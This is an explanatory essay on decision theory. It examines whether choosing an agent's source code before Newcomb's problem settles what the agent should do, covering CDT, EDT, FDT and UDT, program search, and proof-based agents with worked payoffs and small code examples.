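# Choosing an agent's source code before the game begins: how the argument works and whether it makes sense

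## The argument and the ideas it relies on

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose when it is uncertain about the outcome. Most of the field concerns which single act an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Since at least 2009, some writers, many of them interested in artificial intelligence, have instead started by asking which source code an agent should have when it enters a situation. They infer from the answer what the agent should do once it is there. The inference has the form "the best program does X, so the agent should do X". Its standard example is a puzzle about two boxes.

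### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record forecast the agent's choice earlier. She put the million in box B if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. She has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

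The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, described a being that has never, so far as the reader knows, made a wrong prediction. Later writers often call the predictor Omega, and some give her a definite accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set it at 99%. The four possible results are these:

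| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Anyone who reads down the columns will want both boxes. The million is already there or it isn't, and in either case two boxes hold $1,000 more than one. Decision theorists call this reasoning dominance, because one option does better than the other in every possible state of the world. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) made the point with an onlooker who can see into both boxes and, whatever she sees, wants the agent to take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports Howard Sobel's view that this holds even with a perfect predictor, because an agent who takes one box and collects the million would still have collected more by taking both.

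The case for taking only box B starts from the predictor's record. People who take only box B nearly always find the million in it, while people who take both boxes nearly always find it empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, the average takings are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, according to Slate. Defenders of one-boxing think a theory of rational choice should reflect the fact that one-boxers fare better. Two-boxers usually reply that this is an odd problem that rewards irrational people.

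Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split almost evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited by the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one. Two-boxers also disagree about why taking both boxes is rational. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle behind the usual argument with counterexamples. They instead defend two-boxing by tying rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

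### Acts, policies and programs

An act is what the agent does in one situation, given what it has seen, such as taking only box B in Newcomb's problem. A policy lists what the agent would do after each thing it might observe. In Newcomb's problem the agent sees the same scene whether box B is full or empty, so its policy has a single entry and looks just like an act.

The difference appears if box B is made of glass. The agent then sees whether B is full or empty, and in either case it can take one box or both. That gives four policies, such as "take one box if B is full and both if B is empty".

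A program, or source code, is the text or mechanism that produces the policy. Different programs can produce the same policy. One program might work through the payoffs at length and conclude that it should one-box, while another is a single line that always returns "one box". Under the payoffs in the table above, both would earn the same money from a predictor who cares only about the choice. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026), for example, uses "policy" to mean the program itself.

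### Four decision theories

All the theories in the dispute tell an agent to maximize expected utility. For an act A, this means taking each state S the world might be in, multiplying the value of doing A in that state by the probability of S if the agent does A, and adding up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

The disagreement is over how to read "the probability of S if the agent does A". The philosopher Will MacAskill, a critic of the newer theories, sorts the readings by which non-causal correlations between an act and the rest of the world each theory counts (*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, 2019).

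Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, the agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. The agent can't now change what is in box B, so the chance that the box is full is the same for both acts, and a CDT agent takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

Under **evidential decision theory (EDT)**, the agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, which means reading P(S if A) as an ordinary conditional probability. Leaving the $1,000 behind is strong evidence that box B is full, so an EDT agent takes only box B.

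In Yudkowsky and Soares's **functional decision theory (FDT)**, the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would yield the best result. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor made her forecast from an accurate model of that function. When the agent imagines the function returning "one box", it therefore also imagines that box B is full, so it one-boxes.

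**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** evaluates policies instead of single acts, so the agent should follow the policy that looked best before it made any observation. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes an agent that first computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, without consulting any input. When an input arrives, the agent returns the output that the best mapping assigns to that input.

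In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, a UDT agent one-boxes, as FDT and EDT agents do. UDT and EDT differ when box B is made of glass. Suppose the predictor fills box B only for agents who would leave box A behind even on seeing box B empty. In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski discusses such a case and explains that an EDT agent who sees an empty box B takes the $1,000, because it already knows the box is empty. A UDT agent leaves the $1,000, because agents with that policy find box B full.

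Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov with inventing UDT. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) quotes a 2019 definition by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, on which a UDT agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to do. Yudkowsky groups FDT, UDT and their relatives under the name logical decision theory (LDT). Their common principle, according to the Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem*, is to decide as though one were choosing the logical output of one's own decision algorithm.

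### From choosing an act to choosing source code

Source code entered this debate with the first statement of UDT, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must produce an output string Y. Dai wrote that running S is no answer to how it should choose Y, because the question is "what S should be in the first place".

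Stephen Casper put the idea more bluntly in a January 2020 forum post defending FDT. In his view, decision theory is about what type of source code an agent should be running, not which choice it should make with some unpredictable free will. If an accurate predictor exists, Casper reasoned, then the agent is predictable and simply executes its code. Once the predictor expects two-boxing, box B is empty and the agent can do no better than take both boxes. On his account, the CDT agent's mistake is therefore being a CDT agent, not taking both boxes.

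Casper added a second claim, which has caused at least as much argument, that FDT is what results when one uses CDT to select the source code with which to enter the game. The code exists before the prediction and causes it, because the predictor studies the code, and the code later causes the act. A causal decision theorist who could choose the code beforehand would therefore choose code that one-boxes, without having to believe in backward causation. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about commitments. A CDT agent will accept an offer to bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecast, because the commitment makes the million much more likely.

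Casper's wording differs from that of Yudkowsky and Soares, though. The FDT agent they describe considers what would happen if its own decision process reached a different conclusion, not what would happen if it used some other process. Choosing among programs is not obviously the same as settling the output of the program one already has, and a reader can easily miss the shift from one description to the other.

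A commenter on Casper's post accepted that his account clears FDT of the charge of backwards causation, but found it strange that it requires us to imagine a decision made outside the universe. An agent gets its code from its upbringing, training or manufacture, and is already running that code by the time it can think about the matter. In Casper's account, someone who is not part of the game's world nonetheless chooses the agent's program before the game begins. We can call this imagined decider the outside chooser. A designer, by contrast, is a real person or process inside the world that shapes an agent's program, such as an engineer who writes a robot's code before sending it out. The commenter could see the sense in a designer's choice, but found it harder to see why an agent should care what an outside chooser would pick, knowing that no such choice took place.

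### The argument in numbered form

Casper's principle and the use people make of it can be set out in four lines:

1. The game can be written as a function that takes the agent's program and returns a payoff.
2. Some program scores best on that function.
3. That program does X.
4. Therefore the agent in the game should do X.

In Newcomb's problem, X is taking only box B. The argument is appealing partly because it seems to avoid the deadlock over the payoff table. CDT and EDT agents disagree about what to do at the boxes, but both would prefer to have arrived there with one-boxing code. That agreement would end the dispute if it also settled what to do at the boxes.

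Premise 1 looks like a formality, and in one tradition it is close to a definition. Demski defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a utility and a record of what happened in the world. But writing the game this way may already favour FDT. According to *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search*, CDT relies on the agent being able to override its own program at the moment of choice without the predictor having foreseen it, and such a function leaves out that possibility. If so, the disagreement between CDT and FDT about how to play the game starts with a disagreement about what the game is. The way to test premise 1 is to write the game out in full.

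The claim in premise 2 that a program "scores best" requires someone to compare the programs at a given time, with given information and a given theory of expected utility. In Casper's version, the outside chooser does this before the game, using CDT. The result might be different with another chooser, a later time or another theory. Premise 2 also requires a list of programs to compare, and if an agent's code is already fixed, it is unclear in what sense the other programs on the list are available.

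Premise 3 calls for a check on exactly how the payoffs depend on the program. Whether it helps the agent to copy the winning program's choices depends on why that program won. If the predictor responds only to choices, any program that makes the same choices earns the same money. If the predictor inspects the text of the code and pays for a particular way of reaching the decision, an agent with different code gains nothing by copying those choices.

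The word "should" first appears in line 4. The three premises above it describe a function, its highest value and the behaviour of one program, and no advice to the agent follows from them without a further assumption, roughly that an agent ought to do what the best program would do in its place. Many causal decision theorists can accept the premises but reject this assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still irrational to one-box when the time comes. In Demski's terms, the argument starts from the design stance, where we judge a decision procedure by how it performs in a problem, and ends in the advice stance, where we look for the best recommendation to an agent already in a particular situation.

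The commenter's worry about the outside chooser also applies to line 4, where the imagined choice becomes binding on a real agent. A clearer test case is a robot whose engineer really did choose its code, at a known time and for known reasons. The remaining question is whether the engineer's good reasons for writing the code are also reasons for the robot to do what the code makes it do.

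## Writing the game as a function of the program

The argument's first premise is that someone can write the game as a function that takes the agent's program and returns a payoff. Wei Dai did something close to this in 2009, and Beren Millidge did it more directly in June 2026, in *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search*. In Dai's version, the program inside the game chooses, while in Millidge's, a search routine outside the game tries one program after another.

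### Dai's version: a world that calls the agent

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considered an algorithm S that receives an input X, and asked what follows if S returns the output Y instead of some other string Z. If a program P calls S as a subroutine, P will receive Y instead of Z, and the rest of its run may change. Dai called these changes the computational consequences of Y. He also allowed for logical consequences, which affect programs that never call S but call another algorithm S′ that returns the same output as S for every input. This covers a predictor who never runs the agent's code but has a model of it that reaches the same results.

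To get from computations to the physical world, Dai treated the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine. An agent may not know which universe it is in, so it works with a list of candidate programs P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function over their execution histories, the full records of how they run. For each possible output Y, the agent asks how likely each combination of histories E would be if it returned Y. It then returns the output with the highest value of

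Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

where P_Y(E) is that probability and U(E) is the utility of the histories. Dai left the estimating to a "mathematical intuition subroutine". This was a placeholder, because how to handle uncertainty about logical and mathematical facts was, as he said, an open problem. So was the faithful translation of preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

One of Dai's examples is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's code, the agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses keeps its $100 either way. Paying is therefore the better output for the input "heads", even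 though an agent that receives this input knows it can no longer get the $10,000.

The procedure keeps the tails branch because S's answer on "heads" still affects what happens there. The agent can ignore any world program that never calls S with the present input and doesn't depend logically on the answer. Dai's second example shows that ordinary learning then reappears. If S must forecast draws from an urn of five red and five white balls, the best-scoring answer each time is the share of red among the balls still in the urn.

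### Millidge's version: a search over programs

Millidge uses two functions. Policy takes observations and returns actions, and Env takes an entire policy and returns a utility. His policies are programs in the sense used above. The best one is

Policy* = argmax Env(Policy)

where "argmax" picks out the policy that gives the highest value. The search goes down a list of programs, plays the game with each and keeps the top scorer. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem comes to a few lines:

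```
def newcomb(program):
    prediction = program()             # the predictor runs the code
    if prediction == "one box":
        box_B = 1000000
    else:
        box_B = 0
    choice = program()                 # the player runs the same code
    if choice == "one box":
        return box_B
    else:
        return box_B + 1000
```

The function calls the program twice, once for the forecast and once for the choice. A program that always one-boxes scores $1,000,000, and one that always two-boxes scores $1,000. The two calls agree because they run the same code, not because the second alters the first.

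Millidge writes the prisoner's dilemma between identical twins in the same way, calling the program once for each twin. Twins who both cooperate score 10 each, and twins who both defect score −5. A twin who defected against a cooperator would score 20, but that can't happen when both moves come from the same deterministic program. The search therefore returns the program that cooperates. In his view, a perfect predictor and an identical twin are logically the same thing.

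### When the predictor is sometimes wrong

A fallible predictor needs one change. Let the forecast match the program's choice with probability p and be the opposite otherwise. One-boxing code finds the million whenever the predictor is right, and two-boxing code finds it whenever she is wrong:

One-boxing code: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing code: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

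At 99% accuracy these formulas give the averages already quoted, $990,000 and $11,000. (In Yudkowsky and Soares, a figure of $999,000 for an EDT agent that one-boxes is a slip for $990,000.)

The two programs do equally well when p × $1,000,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000, which gives p = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 50.05%.

| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxing code | Two-boxing code |
|---|---|---|
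| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The break-even accuracy is so low because the visible prize is small compared with the hidden one. For a visible prize k and a hidden prize M, it is ½ + k/(2M). If box A held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time for one-boxing code to have the higher expected payoff.

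This also assumes that she is equally good at spotting both kinds of player. If she is right about one-boxers with probability a and about two-boxers with probability b, one-boxing code does better when a + b is greater than 1.001. A predictor who expects everyone to two-box has an a of 0 and a b of 1, so she gives nobody a reason to enter with one-boxing code, even though she may have a good record in a population of two-boxers.

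Causal decision theorists can accept every number in the table as a statement about how programs fare, but a CDT agent facing the boxes calculates the value of her acts differently. Suppose she expects to take both boxes and knows that the predictor is 99% accurate. She then thinks there is a 1% chance that box B is full, and she uses that same probability to evaluate both acts. By her calculation, taking both boxes is worth $11,000 and taking only box B is worth $10,000. Her figure for two-boxing matches the one from the program search, but her figure for one-boxing is $980,000 lower.

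### CDT as an override

Millidge traces this gap to the game itself. In his account, the CDT agent is playing a version of Newcomb's problem with one extra line after the player's program has run:

```
    choice = program()
    choice = override()                # replaces the program's choice
```

The predictor examined the program but cannot foresee the override. The idea of an override comes from causal modelling, where an intervention sets a variable to some value and disconnects it from whatever normally determines it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote this operation as do(·), and formal statements of CDT often use it to represent an act. Millidge treats it as overwriting a value while the program is running. He imagines an agent whose code one-boxes, so the predictor puts the million in box B. At the last moment a cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware, and the agent takes both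 boxes and gets the contents of both.

Millidge says that CDT is right and agents should two-box if they have overrides that no predictor can foresee. They should one-box if only the program can vary, which the predictor can study. He concludes that the theories differ on what interventions the world allows, and that Newcomb's problem is not really a paradox about rational choice.

It helps to write out the payoffs for every combination of program and final choice, again with a perfect predictor:

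| | Final choice: box B only | Final choice: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Program one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Program two-boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

These are the four payoffs of the original problem, with the program in place of the prediction. Without an override, the final choice always matches the program, so the only possible payoffs are $1,000,000 and $1,000. With an override, all four are possible, and in each row taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Program search compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, while CDT compares the two cells within a row.

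A causal decision theorist could accept the table in this account of her view, but she would have good reason to reject the belief that comes with it, because she doesn't think she can surprise the predictor. Carl, the CDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares, is smart enough to know that he will take both boxes and how accurate the predictor has been. His case for two-boxing is the dominance argument, which doesn't require a cosmic ray.

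CDT doesn't depend on the do operator either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some causal decision theorists don't endorse the graphical equations, and that any version of CDT will two-box if it treats the act as causally independent of the prediction. They describe the scenarios an agent imagines when weighing its options as tools, like notes on scratch paper, rather than beliefs about what might happen. They also quote the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that decision theories disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". On that view, CDT and FDT can agree about everything that will happen in the game and everything that physically could happen, and still recommend different acts.

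Still, Millidge's view has some merit. After Carl walks away from a perfect predictor with $1,000, he says he would have left with nothing had he taken one box. He is describing a case in which a perfect predictor made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares call this an impossible intervention, and they argue that it affects Carl's behaviour in a case called Death in Damascus. Death is a perfect predictor who will be waiting in whichever city Carl chooses, and Carl values survival at $1,000,000. For $1 he can buy a truly random coin that would give him a 50% chance of escape. He turns it down because his calculation treats Death's location as independent of his own choice and so already gives his best option at least a 50% chance of survival, even though he fully believes that he will die without the coin.

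If their analysis is correct, Carl chooses as though he had an override while believing that he has none. That supports a weaker claim than Millidge's: CDT evaluates acts as if the agent could override its own program. This is a defect only if the scenarios an agent imagines have to be possible, and FDT can't meet that standard either, because a deterministic function has only one output for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the scenarios FDT agents imagine also contain impossibilities.

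Other writers think CDT's model of the world leaves something out, but a missing variable can't be the whole reason CDT agents two-box. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), CDT has no model of the agent's own decision function and represents all actions as "sourceless". *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that both CDT and EDT agents fail to capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem accurately. Yet one of the causal graphs that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for CDT agents includes a predisposition that influences both the prediction and the act, and a CDT agent using it still two-boxes. The agent's choice depends on which variable it imagines changing, and CDT agents imagine changing the act.

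### Where the program is called

Writing the game as code makes its author decide, line by line, what depends on the program. Many people, for example, find the smoking lesion problem hard to tell apart from Newcomb's. In it, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In the version used by Yudkowsky and Soares, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000, the same stakes as in Newcomb's problem. In code, the line that decides whether the agent gets cancer contains no call to the program, so a program that chooses to smoke scores $1,000 more than one that abstains. In Newcomb's problem, the line that fills the box does call the program, so a program that gives up the $1,000 scores higher.

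Code also exposes details that the English story leaves vague. Suppose a program one-boxes 51% of the time, at random. If the predictor runs it once and goes by the result, such a program expects about $510,000, and the player would do better with code that always one-boxes. If she works out the program's probabilities and fills box B whenever one-boxing is the likelier choice, the same program expects $1,000,490 and beats every program that always makes the same choice. Both predictors fit the description "she fills the box if she expects one-boxing". (Some games go further and pay according to the text of the code, which the function can also represent.)

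The trouble is that more than one function can fit the same physical facts. Someone raised this in an early forum discussion of UDT, using a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box. Applied to the ordinary problem, the objection is that the predictor's line could just as well read:

```
    prediction = code_on_file()        # fixed copy of the player's actual code
```

The copy on file is identical to the player's actual code, so for that code the new function returns the same payoff as the old one. The two functions differ only when someone tries out a different program. In the new function, the prediction and the contents of box B then stay the same, so two-boxing code scores $1,000 more than one-boxing code. This gives the causal decision theorist her answer without any override. The objector worried that UDT begs the question, because anyone who picks the old function over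 the new one has already decided what depends on the agent's choice.

One reply was that the world program is part of the problem's description, so if two translations disagree, the problem was underspecified. The objector answered that the physical facts were fully specified, and that only what would have happened if the player had chosen differently was missing, which is a decision theory's job to work out.

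The objection is good, but how much it matters depends on who is using the function. An engineer might want to know how various robots would do if she sent them in. The predictor will examine whichever robot turns up, so the first function is correct and the second gives false forecasts for every robot except the one on file. For a player already at the boxes, the prediction has been made and the predictor won't examine another robot. Choosing between the two functions then amounts to choosing between one-boxing and two-boxing. Premise 1 therefore holds in the engineer's case but is open to dispute in the player's.

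### Closer to UDT than to the published FDT

Millidge presents his search as a clearer definition of FDT. The formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper is different, though. Leaving out some of their notation, it is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over acts a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's beliefs, G is a map of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. For each possible act, the agent supposes that its decision function returns that act on the observation it has actually made, and works out how good the outcome would be. Millidge's search instead compares whole policies.

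Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this second approach policy selection and describes it as the first of two ideas behind UDT. UDT did not fully include this idea at first. McAllister explains that the original theory, UDT1, looks for the best output for the input it has received. The revised version, UDT1.1, searches over complete mappings. Dai had assumed that good single outputs would produce a good overall strategy until he found an apparent counterexample, as he explains in a passage quoted in *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*.

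A small game shows how the assumption can fail. Two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, and each receives its room number, 1 or 2, as input. Each must press button A or button B, and they win only if they press different buttons. An agent that considers only input 1 has no reason to prefer either button, because the right one depends on what it would do on input 2. An agent that compares whole mappings from inputs to buttons can pick "A on 1, B on 2" and win every time.

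In McAllister's notation, UDT1.1 maximizes EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where f is a mapping and M(f, E) is the probability of the histories E if the agent implements f. If the agent knows exactly how the world runs, M gives probability 1 to a single set of histories for each mapping, and EU(f) is the utility of those histories. That is Millidge's Env, except that his takes programs instead of mappings. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their notes that they also prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies. They used single acts to simplify the explanation and believe the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. Millidge's formula is therefore close to the theory they prefer but differs from the one they wrote down.

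Someone can choose between policies without accepting FDT or UDT. Casper, who argued that CDT would select one-boxing code, also describes updateless versions of CDT and EDT in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020). Updateless CDT one-boxes even when the boxes are transparent, for the same causal reason. A causal decision theorist can therefore read Env(Policy) as an ordinary causal calculation made earlier.

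### What the search takes for granted

Running the search requires all of Env, including the predictor's full source code. Millidge explicitly sets aside how an agent would build such a model and how it would search a set of programs that may be infinite. His examples have two programs each. In some games the function never returns a value, for instance when each player tries to simulate the other and neither simulation finishes. Millidge suggests letting programs randomize or using reflective oracles, which are idealized devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that use the same device. Dai's version assumes less about the world, because S has to work out which programs might be calling it. His "mathematical intuition" must therefore supply the information that Millidge's version is given in advance as Env.

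The search also needs something that is free to vary the program. In Millidge's code, a routine outside the game does this. It takes Env and a list of programs and returns the winner. The predictor never examines this routine, and Env never calls it.

Suppose the player at the boxes runs the search herself. The predictor must then predict the search routine, not any of the programs on its list. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a theory of this kind, which they called FDT′. An FDT′ agent asks how it would do with each of several other decision functions and then copies the best. They found that this gains nothing over FDT. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts as if that function behaved like the one it is considering. If its actual function doesn't behave that way, the agent is again supposing something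 logically impossible.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz identifies the same supposition in FDT itself. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent must suppose that FDT recommends it, and Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly treat such suppositions as counterpossible, meaning that they may be logically impossible. Millidge's notation avoids this difficulty because `program` is a variable set by someone other than the player, and the predictor's line and the player's line both use its value. An engineer building robots can try as many programs as she likes, but the player's program was already set before the game began.

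## Whether an agent with fixed code can choose it

Casper's principle requires an agent to ask what source code it should be running. But the agent is already running some code when it asks this, and that code will shape its answer. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has also finished studying the code by then. It therefore seems too late for the player to choose its code, which is the only thing that affects what is in box B.

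### Code that picks code

A commenter on Casper's post raised two problems with taking the principle literally. First, if an agent can choose its code, CDT and EDT agents will choose the same code as an FDT agent because they all want the million, so the principle would give nobody a reason to prefer FDT. Second, if decisions result from source code, the choice of new code results from the old code, which resulted from still older code, and so on without end.

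For any real agent, the regress ends at code that the agent did not choose. The principle still fails, because nobody in the game can then follow it. Another commenter thought that even the word "should" was out of place, because whatever the player concludes it should do is already in its code. On this view, the only consistent question is what the predictor predicted.

Casper responded to the worry that people don't control their source code by saying that they can install new habits and ways of thinking. He considered the remaining difficulties technical, not philosophical. Someone who expects to meet predictors could make a habit of one-boxing, and a later predictor would detect it. But a player who first hears of the game when the boxes are on the table can only acquire the habit after the prediction has been made. If the predictor foresaw that the player would acquire it, she did so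 by studying the earlier code that led to it, so the original worry applies to that code.

Casper also distinguished two views of an agent. On the object view, the agent is a part of the world whose behaviour follows from its own state and its surroundings. On the agent view, we ask what kind of agent to be or to design. He thought we need both, because we couldn't understand many of the puzzles without the object view and would have little reason to discuss what anyone should do without the agent view. The commenter he was answering agreed, but warned against mixing them. Casper's own principle comes close to mixing them, because it takes the object view of the player's choice, which the code has already settled, but the agent view of the code, which it treats as still open.

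*Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* makes a similar distinction using the example of a student who can either study for Friday's exam or go to the beach. The student believes that the universe is deterministic, infers that the result is already fixed, and concludes that studying is pointless. But the result is fixed partly because the student's choice is fixed. If we look only at what will actually happen, there is one choice and one result, so there is nothing to decide. If we imagine alternatives, the student passes in the world where they study and fails in the world where they go to the beach. The student's mistake is to imagine different choices while keeping the actual result fixed.

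A player who says "my code is fixed, so it doesn't matter what I do" is making the student's mistake. Deliberation still has a point when the code is fixed, but the fixed code raises the question of what the player should imagine being different when comparing taking one box with taking two.

### Determining the output of a fixed algorithm

One commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, rejected Casper's wording while defending the kind of theory Casper had in mind. On this account, an LDT agent determines the output of the algorithm it already has, rather than choosing an algorithm. Its source code and decision rule stay the same throughout. Its deliberation is the running of that code, which includes comparing the payoffs of its options. Because the agent never selects any code, the regress doesn't start.

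The commenter illustrated this with a game that has no boxes and no prediction. Omega unexpectedly tells you that it will give you $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that you raise your hand now. Separately, someone will pay you $1,000 if you keep your hand still.

A CDT agent treats the past as settled. Let q be the probability it assigns to the universe having been in a state that implied a raised hand. It then compares:

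Raise the hand: q × $1,000,000

Keep it still: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Keeping still pays $1,000 more whatever q is, so the CDT agent keeps its hand down. It would have raised its hand only if it had learned of the game more than a minute earlier and had been able to replace its algorithm with "Son-of-CDT", the program that a CDT agent would install in itself if it could. An LDT agent raises its hand. It reasons that if its algorithm returns "raise", the earlier state implied a raised hand and it will get the million, but if its algorithm returns "keep still", the earlier state implied keeping still and it will get $1,000.

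The commenter describes this as controlling a fact about the past without changing it. It was always true that the hand would go up, because the algorithm would compare the payoffs and return "raise".

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but there the predictor can make a mistake, so a two-boxer might get $1,001,000. Here nobody can keep still and collect the million, because if the earlier state had implied a raised hand, the hand would have gone up. Unlike Newcomb's problem, the example also depends on determinism. If physics leaves some things to chance, the earlier state may not have implied either action. Omega would then owe nothing, and keeping still would be the only way to earn money.

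Accepting this argument also requires more than accepting the usual defence of one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviours of two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both systems compute it. In Newcomb's problem, the two systems are the player and the predictor's model of the player. In the raised-hand game, no second system has computed what the agent will do. The earlier state only contained the agent and its surroundings, and the movement followed from them by physical law. Someone who one-boxes because the predictor ran a copy of her reasoning could therefore keep her hand still without contradicting herself.

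The reply removes the regress, but it doesn't show that LDT is right. A CDT agent also determines the output of a fixed algorithm by running it, and that output is "keep still". The two agents differ in which other facts they change when they imagine a different output.

### Choosing how the code behaves

Another commenter answered the regress by distinguishing a program from its behaviour. On this account, you choose what sort of source code you have and how it behaves, but not the code itself. You are the source code, and by running you determine what can be predicted about you.

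The commenter made this more precise using an idea from the theory of programming languages. Suppose a table lists everything a program might observe, with a blank beside each entry for the program's response. The code works as a rule for filling in blanks, given what the table already contains. We start with an empty table and apply the rule repeatedly until nothing changes. A table that the rule leaves unchanged is called a fixed point, and the one we reach this way describes the program's actual behaviour.

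Take the version of Newcomb's problem with a glass box B, and a program with two instructions: "If B is full, take one box. If B is empty, do whatever you would do if it were full." The table fills up like this:

| | Response if B is full | Response if B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Start | blank | blank |
| After one pass | one box | blank |
| After two passes | one box | one box |
| After three passes | one box | one box |

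Some rules have more than one fixed point. Suppose the instructions are "If B is full, do whatever you would do if it were empty" and "If B is empty, do whatever you would do if it were full". A table with "one box" in both places satisfies the rule, and so does a table with "both boxes" in both places. But a computer running this program would loop forever without responding. The description therefore uses the least fixed point, which contains only what the code forces and is here the blank table. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge likewise start with a "totally undefined partial function" as the least element.

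On this view, the agent decides which table its code produces. Predictions and payoffs then follow from the table, whatever the code looks like. A sceptic in the same discussion asked how this differs from what EDT already allows, and how an agent would choose between being the kind of code that pays a driver for rescuing it from a desert and the kind that doesn't. Someone answered that whichever option the agent picks, its source code will have been such that it picked that option. The sceptic pointed out that compatibilists, who think free choice can exist in a deterministic world, understand every choice this way, and that this poses no problem for EDT.

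The sceptic is right that any agent that deliberates settles how its code behaves, whichever decision theory it follows. A given piece of code also produces only one table, so the agent can't be choosing among several tables that its code might equally well have produced. To compare options at all, it must be able to reason about outputs that its code will never return.

### An agent that can read its own code

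*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes a program that does exactly this while knowing everything about itself. The setting is a deterministic world containing a deterministic agent. A function called `world()` calls a function called `agent()` and returns a utility, and the agent can read the source code of both. With 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, Newcomb's problem becomes:

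```
def world():
    box_A = 1000
    box_B = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box_B + (box_A if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The agent searches through mathematical proofs, up to some maximum length, for theorems of the form "agent() == A implies world() == U". It then returns the A with the largest U it has found. Here it easily proves that returning 2 implies $1,000 and that returning 1 implies $1,000,000, so it returns 1. Both theorems follow from the text of `world()` alone, so the agent doesn't need to examine its own code.

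This appears not to work, because a false statement implies anything in ordinary logic. The agent in fact returns 1, so "agent() == 2" is false, and "agent() == 2 implies world() == 5,000,000" is therefore true. An agent that acted on this implication would take both boxes in the hope of getting five million dollars.

The agent is safe because it acts only on what it can prove. Suppose it found a proof that two-boxing implies $5,000,000. That is more than a million, so it would return 2. The premise would then be true, and `world()` would have to return both $5,000,000 and $1,000. If the axioms behind the proofs are consistent, this can't happen, so the agent will never find such a proof.

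The agent can't use this argument to prove that it will return 1 and not 2. Such a proof would bring back all the absurd implications. The argument assumes that the axioms are consistent, as the comments on the post explain, and the agent can't prove that. (By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.) The agent can therefore know its own code perfectly and still treat both outputs as open until it returns one of them.

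The example's author said that was its purpose and admitted that the method is completely impractical. When `world()` calls the agent explicitly, the method offers little beyond replacing each call with a constant and checking which constant gives the highest return. Millidge's program search does much the same from outside the game, while the proof-searching agent does it from inside and compares outputs instead of programs.

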